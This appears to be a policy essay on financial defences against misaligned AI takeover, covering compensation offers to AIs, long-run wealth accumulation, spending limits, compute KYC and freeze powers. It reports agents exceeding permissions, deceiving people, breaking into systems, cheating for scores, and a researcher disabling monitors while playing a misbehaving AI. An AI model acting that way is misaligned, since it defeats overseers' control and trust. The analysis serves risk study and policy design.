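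An easily satisfied AI is safer only if it trusts the offer. If it thought there was only a 15 per cent chance that people would let it keep the 1 per cent, it would do better to take the gamble. It might also want power to protect what it had, like the AI that keeps checking its paperclip.

The compensation memo applies similar reasoning to an AI that can't take over itself but could help others do so. People would promise to pay the AI generously if they stayed in control and it had cooperated. Let *u* be the value of that payment to the AI, *T* the value of an AI takeover, *w* the chance that people win anyway, and *d* the chance that the AI's defection makes them lose. The AI should cooperate if

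*uw* > (*T* − *u*)*d*

With *T* at 1, *w* at 0.9 and *d* at 0.01, the payment has to be worth only about 1.1 per cent of a takeover. If *w* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.2, it has to be worth more than 20 per cent. So a small payment may be enough to keep a minor AI cooperative, even one with unlimited ambitions, but an AI whose choice could decide the outcome would need a much better offer. The memo suggests that some AIs might want nothing more once they had a trillion dollars. AIs with short-term goals wouldn't value a distant payment, so the memo proposes giving them immediate rewards that don't help a takeover, such as computing time in a secure environment.

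### Whether early wealth could last

A patient and ambitious AI could try to get a small share of the world's wealth early and keep it. Paul Christiano has argued that the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI arrives may have very long-lasting effects. He starts with a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls resources today also controls what those resources produce tomorrow. Impatient owners consume part of their wealth while patient owners reinvest, so patient owners eventually hold nearly everything and their shares stop changing.

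History hasn't worked like this. Christiano's main explanation is that the most important resource has been people, whom nobody can fully own or control. Someone with 1 per cent of the world's capital gets only about 0.3 per cent of the world's output, because most income goes to wages. Governments also tax or confiscate fortunes, and owners die, and their heirs and managers want different things.

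AI could weaken each of these obstacles. If machines did all the work, the income that now goes to wages would go to whoever owned the machines. An owner could build new machines that share its values and have the same manager, or exact copies of that manager, run its affairs indefinitely. AIs with political rights might also be able to resist redistribution. Christiano found the conclusion plausible but far from certain.

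Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reaches a similar conclusion about human fortunes. He expects that after full automation, without heavy taxes on capital, almost everything would end up with the people who were already rich, saved the most and invested for the highest long-run returns. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell added that people who never tire of more capital would save more and eventually own most of it. Patel suggested that selection would favour AIs and firms of that kind, so a few of them might be enough to shape the whole economy. The economist Alex Imas replied that most people's desire for wealth levels off, though he agreed that someone who valued accumulation for its own sake would behave as Patel described.

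The argument works only if property stays secure for a very long time. Suppose everyone earns 10 per cent a year on their wealth, an AI with 1 per cent of all wealth reinvests everything, and everyone else spends a tenth of their returns. The AI would need about 500 years to own half of all wealth. If it had a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything to a war, a new law or a discovery of its aims, its chance of keeping its wealth that long would be below 1 per cent. Patience alone builds influence very slowly. The AI would do much better if it could also earn higher returns than everyone else.

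Christiano's model also assumes that other people recognise what the AI or its allies own, so it fits human investors or AIs with property rights better than a fugitive AI with a hidden account.

### What present systems seem to want

The evidence so far points mostly to short-term aims. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, describes a study in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. But METR was not aware of any agents taking "egregious actions to gain long-term power" outside artificial scenarios. The underlying assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), ended on 16 March, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

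The break-in hasn't clearly changed this picture. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of lectures from November, Christiano (2026) argues that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He thinks the break-in went almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles and weren't ambitious enough to take over fully. The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), an opinion column, also blames training that rewards narrow measures of success, but finds no compelling evidence that better-trained and better-monitored models would escape human control. Christiano is much more worried and puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast as they can.

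An AI whose only goal is a high score on its current task has no use for long-term savings. It might still seek money or chips immediately, and it could do serious damage to get them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined these claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying only on the report itself. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low.

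Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But Anthropic began the search by looking for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed a model that had long-term aims but never went online.

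Patient AIs would have good reason to hide their aims, so finding no evidence of such aims is less reassuring if investigators were unlikely to notice them. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance that current models have hidden long-term aims. If investigators would have noticed such aims 70 per cent of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 3 per cent. If they would have noticed only 20 per cent of the time, it should fall to about 8 per cent.

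METR gives some reasons to expect investigators to notice a misbehaving AI. For hard tasks, the most advanced models relied on written reasoning, which monitors can read, and agents were noticeably weaker at stealth and strategic judgement than at engineering. But a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic, played a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

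A model would show stronger evidence of patience if, unprompted, it accepted a lower score now to keep money, chips or passwords for a later task. Leaving them for its successor would be more worrying still. Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the theft of test tokens fits this description, because the agents were working on tests or a job already under way.

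## Choosing financial defences under uncertainty

Today's AI systems show little sign of patience, but nobody knows whether the first really dangerous AI will save money in secret, get resources without using markets, or already control the resources it needs. Governments, banks and AI companies have to choose their defences before they find out, and they don't have the time or money to adopt them all. A defence that works well in one of these cases could be useless in another.

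### What each financial measure would stop

| Measure | Would stop | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limits, with a person's signature for anything larger | An AI that misuses its owner's money | An AI with money of its own |
| A named party responsible for each agent's account | An AI that opens accounts nobody answers for | An AI with a careless or willing person to answer for it |
| Customer checks by compute sellers | An AI that can pay for chips but has nobody to sign for them | Stolen chips, small orders and chips an AI gets through its job |
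| Powers to freeze funds | An AI whose savings have attracted attention | Savings that nobody suspects, and anything the AI has already bought |
| Repair of weak financial software | An AI that gets its starting money by theft | An AI with paying customers |

Customer checks have an advantage over the other defences because they apply when the AI spends its money. They could catch an AI that banks and police would probably overlook because its income was entirely lawful.

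### What is law or practice in late 2026

Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* explains that developers can already write spending limits into the code that moves cryptocurrency, and can limit how quickly payments go out. For larger sums, a company can require signatures from more than one department. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that participants in a June discussion thought this was technically workable, but noted that the law has no recognised framework for authorising an AI agent to pay.

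A bank can enforce a spending limit only if it knows what the limit is. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Splunk's *The Agent Economy* describes AP2, a payment standard for agents that is meant to fix this with three signed records for each purchase. The first states what the user wants and the most the agent may spend, the second lists the goods, price and seller, and the third specifies the charge. If the user isn't there to approve the purchase, the agent can buy within the limits in the first record.

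People still approve much of what AI agents do. In September 2026, a donor to the food bank charity Trussell discussed the donation with an AI agent but confirmed the payment personally, according to GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026). GoCardless, the payment company that collected the donation, calls it the UK's first live payment of its kind. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cites a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80 per cent had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions.

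UK regulators have partly established who is responsible for AI agents. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA's November guidance leaves responsibility with regulated firms and their senior managers, whether they build an AI system or buy it. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls. Outside finance, Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) says UK regulators hold businesses responsible for what their agents do. However, these duties do little about an escaped AI that no business admits to running, and the FCA is still developing its framework for identifying agents.

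*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a stricter version. Every agent would have an identifier linking it to a legal entity with human oversight, and agents would refuse to trade with any agent that lacked one. An entity backed only by other AIs wouldn't count, which would rule out the companies without human members that Bayern described. A person can already sign a digital credential that the agent presents when it pays, though Clifford Chance reports that few people use such credentials yet.

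Customer checks on compute are further behind. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not yet enacted, but relies on a March 2025 copy of the document. The US government does require similar checks in some cases as a condition for exporting advanced chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Even if the 2024 proposal became law, an AI could avoid its checks by renting through an American company.

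Powers to freeze funds have advanced the most. Stablecoin issuers already freeze tokens, and the US GENIUS Act of July 2025 directs them to have the technical means to do so. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* reports that the main banking regulator's rule for issuers takes effect on 18 January 2027 but leaves duties on money laundering and sanctions to other rules. Those separate rules were still proposals in early November, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026).

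Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) explains that the proposals would require issuers to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy coins. Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* adds that this would include coins that have passed from the issuer's customers to other people. This matters because an AI would probably get its coins from its own customers or victims without dealing with the issuer.

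Repairing financial software mostly takes practice. The Paypers, the trade site Albu writes for, reported in November that UK regulators had issued guidance on cyber resilience for financial firms. A bank can fix its own systems, but decentralised networks are harder to fix. Participants in the Clifford Chance discussion worried that quantum computers might break the signatures that protect crypto wallets, perhaps as early as 2029, and that no central authority could make everyone move to safer ones.

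### Other uses of the same effort

The engineers, investigators and officials who could build these controls could instead secure model weights. An AI can't run a secret business on rented chips if it can't copy itself out of its developer's computers. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend giving only people who need the weights access to them, and looking for employees who might leak them. They want security that could stop a well-funded terrorist group, but they don't call for enough to stop a leading state, because they think that could take years and drive away foreign researchers. A misaligned AI may be harder to stop than a terrorist group, because it already works on the developer's systems.

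Governments could also track chips. Under the same proposals, sellers would need a licence that records who receives each advanced chip, and owners would report every later move. Chips could check their own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres and shut down if somebody took them to the wrong country. Tracking would make it harder for an AI to build a secret data centre, but wouldn't stop it from renting chips in a legitimate one.

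Limits on authority reduce what an AI can do with other people's resources, however much authority it already has. Developers can cut a system's outside connections, give it only short tasks, or have separate software block dangerous actions. These limits put developers at a disadvantage in a competitive industry. Hendrycks and colleagues note that thorough human review slows machines to human speed, and that testing safeguards uses compute that could otherwise speed up development. They propose many layers of defence because they don't expect any single layer to be perfect, but somebody still has to decide which one to build next.

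### A worked comparison

Suppose a government can afford better financial controls or stricter limits on AI authority, but not both. It divides the risk of an AI takeover into four cases and estimates how much each policy would reduce the risk in every case. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Case | Share of the risk | Cut by financial controls | Cut by limits on authority | Points removed by financial controls | Points removed by limits on authority |
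|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden human-level system | 35% | 20% | 5% | 7.00 | 1.75 |
| A fast superintelligence | 20% | 0% | 5% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Lawful accumulation | 25% | 5% | 10% | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Control handed over | 20% | 2% | 20% | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| Total | 100% | | | 8.65 | 9.25 |

The last two columns show the share of the risk multiplied by the cut. In the first case, for example, financial controls remove 20 per cent of the 35 points, or 7 points. Overall, financial controls reduce the risk by 8.65 per cent, and limits on authority reduce it by 9.25 per cent. If the chance of a takeover were initially 10 per cent, financial controls would lower it to about 9.14 per cent and limits on authority to about 9.08 per cent.

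The government should choose limits on authority, but their advantage is small. If it reassigned three points of risk from the fast superintelligence to the hidden human-level system, their shares would become 17 and 38 per cent. Financial controls would then remove 7.6 points of risk from the hidden system, bringing their total to 9.25. Limits on authority would still remove 9.25 points, because they cut the risk by 5 per cent in both cases. The two policies would be equally good, and reassigning any more risk the same way would put financial controls ahead.

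Few people could say whether the share of a fast superintelligence is 20 or 17 per cent, so an argument over which policy is better in general can easily rest on a difference that is hard to justify. If the government could afford both policies, and each worked as well on the risk left by the other as it does alone, together they would reduce the risk by about 17.3 per cent. This is almost the sum of their separate effects, because they reduce risk mostly in different cases.

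### Which belief to investigate first

Some uncertainties in the example don't affect the choice. Limits on authority beat financial controls by five percentage points both against a fast superintelligence and against lawful accumulation, so the way the risk divides between those two cases makes no difference to which policy the government should choose.

The share of the hidden human-level system matters much more, because it is the only case in which financial controls do better. Suppose the government thinks this share is equally likely to be 25 or 45 per cent, with the fast superintelligence making up the difference. If it acts without researching the share, it should choose limits on authority, which reduce the risk by 9.25 per cent. If it does the research first, it can switch to financial controls when the share is 45 per cent and reduce the risk by 10.65 per cent. The average reduction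 is then 9.95 per cent, which is 0.7 percentage points more than without the research. The research is worth doing if the delay adds less risk than that.

This makes it important to learn how fast takeoff would be, since that largely determines whether a human-level system would have time to earn anything, but it is hard to learn in advance. How well financial controls would work against a hidden system matters just as much and is easier to test. If the controls cut the risk in that case by 22 per cent instead of 20, they would remove 9.35 points and be the better choice.

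A government could therefore start by testing the controls. With the agreement of banks and compute sellers, testers could play the part of a hidden AI with a fixed budget and try to rent a thousand chips. The government would count how often somebody refused or reported the order, and compare the results for sellers with and without customer checks. Human testers might be better or worse than a future AI, but the results would be much better evidence than a guess of 20 per cent.

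### Measures that fraud already pays for

A government doesn't need to settle these questions before it adopts a measure that pays for itself. The Legal 500 reports that an FCA official put the cost of financial crime to the UK at roughly £15 billion a year. If a measure cost £300 million a year and reduced that by 3 per cent, it would save £450 million. The country would gain £150 million a year even if no AI ever tried to take over. (These costs and savings are invented too.)

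Banks and governments have growing reasons to act anyway. The UK's fraud reporting service recorded a 370 per cent rise in reports of AI-assisted fraud, according to RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, though some of the rise may come from victims getting better at recognising AI. A power to freeze stablecoins would be useful against ordinary criminals, because stablecoins now account for most illicit activity on blockchains, by an estimate cited in American Banker's *Treasury proposes AML rules for stablecoin issuers*.

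If banks will adopt a measure anyway to stop fraud, people worried about AI takeover achieve little by campaigning for it. They might do more good by working on customer checks for compute. A cloud provider still gets paid when it rents chips to a misaligned AI, so it has much less reason than a bank to pay for checks.

### Why early measures may be worth most

Financial controls are useful mainly while misaligned AIs are capable enough to be dangerous but still have to buy what they need. That period may be short, and laws take a long time to pass and take effect. The US proposal for customer checks at cloud providers is nearly three years old and may still not be law. The GENIUS Act took less time, but its main rule for issuers takes effect a year and a half after the president signed the act.

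Suppose money matters to a misaligned AI for three years, and a new financial control takes two years to put in place. A government that starts work when this period begins gets one year of protection, while one that started a year earlier gets two. If the period lasts only 18 months, the first government gets none.

Stopping an AI early also means confronting it while it is weaker. If an AI doubles its money every month, it has 64 times as much after six months. A bank that closes the AI's account near the start may never learn that the customer was a misaligned AI, but investigators who did find out would have evidence of a dangerous goal before the AI could do much in response.

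Building controls into payment systems now may also be cheaper than adding them later. Participants in the Clifford Chance discussion warned that companies are building the infrastructure for machine payments largely outside existing regulation. But a detailed rule could soon be out of date. One new payment system for agents reportedly handled more than 150 million transactions before its use fell sharply, and OpenAI has withdrawn a pilot that let people buy things through its chatbot. A rule about who is responsible for an agent would probably last longer than one written for a particular payment system.

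### False confidence

Critics worry that financial controls would make people feel safer than they are. A company might trust its agents with a laboratory or a power grid because they had always stayed within their spending limits, but a patient misaligned AI would stay within its limits too. Agents may not even stay within their limits. In an example from the Clifford Chance discussion, a shopper sets a maximum of £200 and the agent finds the product for £202. Participants cited evidence that AI systems already test the boundaries of their instructions, and thought confidence in such limits might be misplaced.

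In the worked example, financial controls remove 8.65 points of risk, so false confidence would make them harmful overall only if it raised the risk from handing over control by more than 40 per cent. But even a 10 per cent rise would add about 2 points of risk, enough to make limits on authority clearly the better choice.

Publishing the failures of financial controls would help firms judge how much to trust their AI agents. The FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Legal 500. If a bank learned that agents had got round their limits at dozens of other firms, it would be less likely to treat its own agents' clean record as proof of good intentions.

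### The burden on lawful users

Controls also hinder people who have done nothing wrong. Banks screen for fraud partly by looking for payments that don't seem human, but automated payments are normal when customers use agents. Participants in the Clifford Chance discussion knew of no satisfactory solution. They also feared that the cost of complying would fall on banks and other regulated firms rather than on the companies that build the underlying technology.

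False alarms could far outnumber real ones. Suppose agents make 10 million payments a month and misaligned AIs are behind 100 of them. A check that catches 90 per cent of the bad payments and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the good ones would raise about 10,090 alarms, of which 90 would be real. Staff who found that more than 99 alarms in 100 were false would soon stop taking them seriously.

Checking large compute orders is more practical than searching every payment for signs of a misaligned AI. If sellers received 1,000 such orders a month from new customers, they could afford to have a person review each one, and the checks wouldn't affect people who use an agent to buy groceries.

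Some controls might even encourage lawful use. Lewis Silkin cites a survey in which 66 per cent of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11 per cent trusted it to place an order. Lukka (2026), in *BFSI Summit*, quotes an Amazon Pay executive who compared liability rules to a car's brakes, which give the driver the confidence to go fast. Payment companies would gain from wider use of agents, which gives them an interest in saying this but also a reason to accept the rules.

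### Pushing AIs towards illegal routes

An AI that couldn't get legitimate accounts might turn to theft or to sellers who don't check who is buying. Worse, according to the argument for trading with AIs, it might be more willing to try to seize power, because an AI that can't earn anything lawfully has less to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues would still withhold property rights from AIs for now. They point out that people can copy an AI in seconds, so AIs with property and votes might soon outnumber humans, and they consider granting such rights irreversible.

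Illegal routes would probably slow a hidden AI down. Victims of crime complain, and participants in the Clifford Chance discussion expected agents without proper certification to find few businesses willing to deal with them. An AI that had to buy from those few would pay more and get less. But if the illegal market were large enough for unregulated sellers to supply a thousand chips as easily as a cloud provider, controls would mainly move the AI to places where investigators were less likely to see it.

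Today's AIs have no secure lawful income, so spending limits and customer checks take little away from them. If people started paying AIs to cooperate, these restrictions could seriously weaken that incentive. People could then hold an AI's earnings in an account with a human trustee, who would pay for things the AI wanted but refuse to buy it weapons or unsupervised compute. The AI would still have something to lose by breaking the law, and people would see everything it bought through the account.
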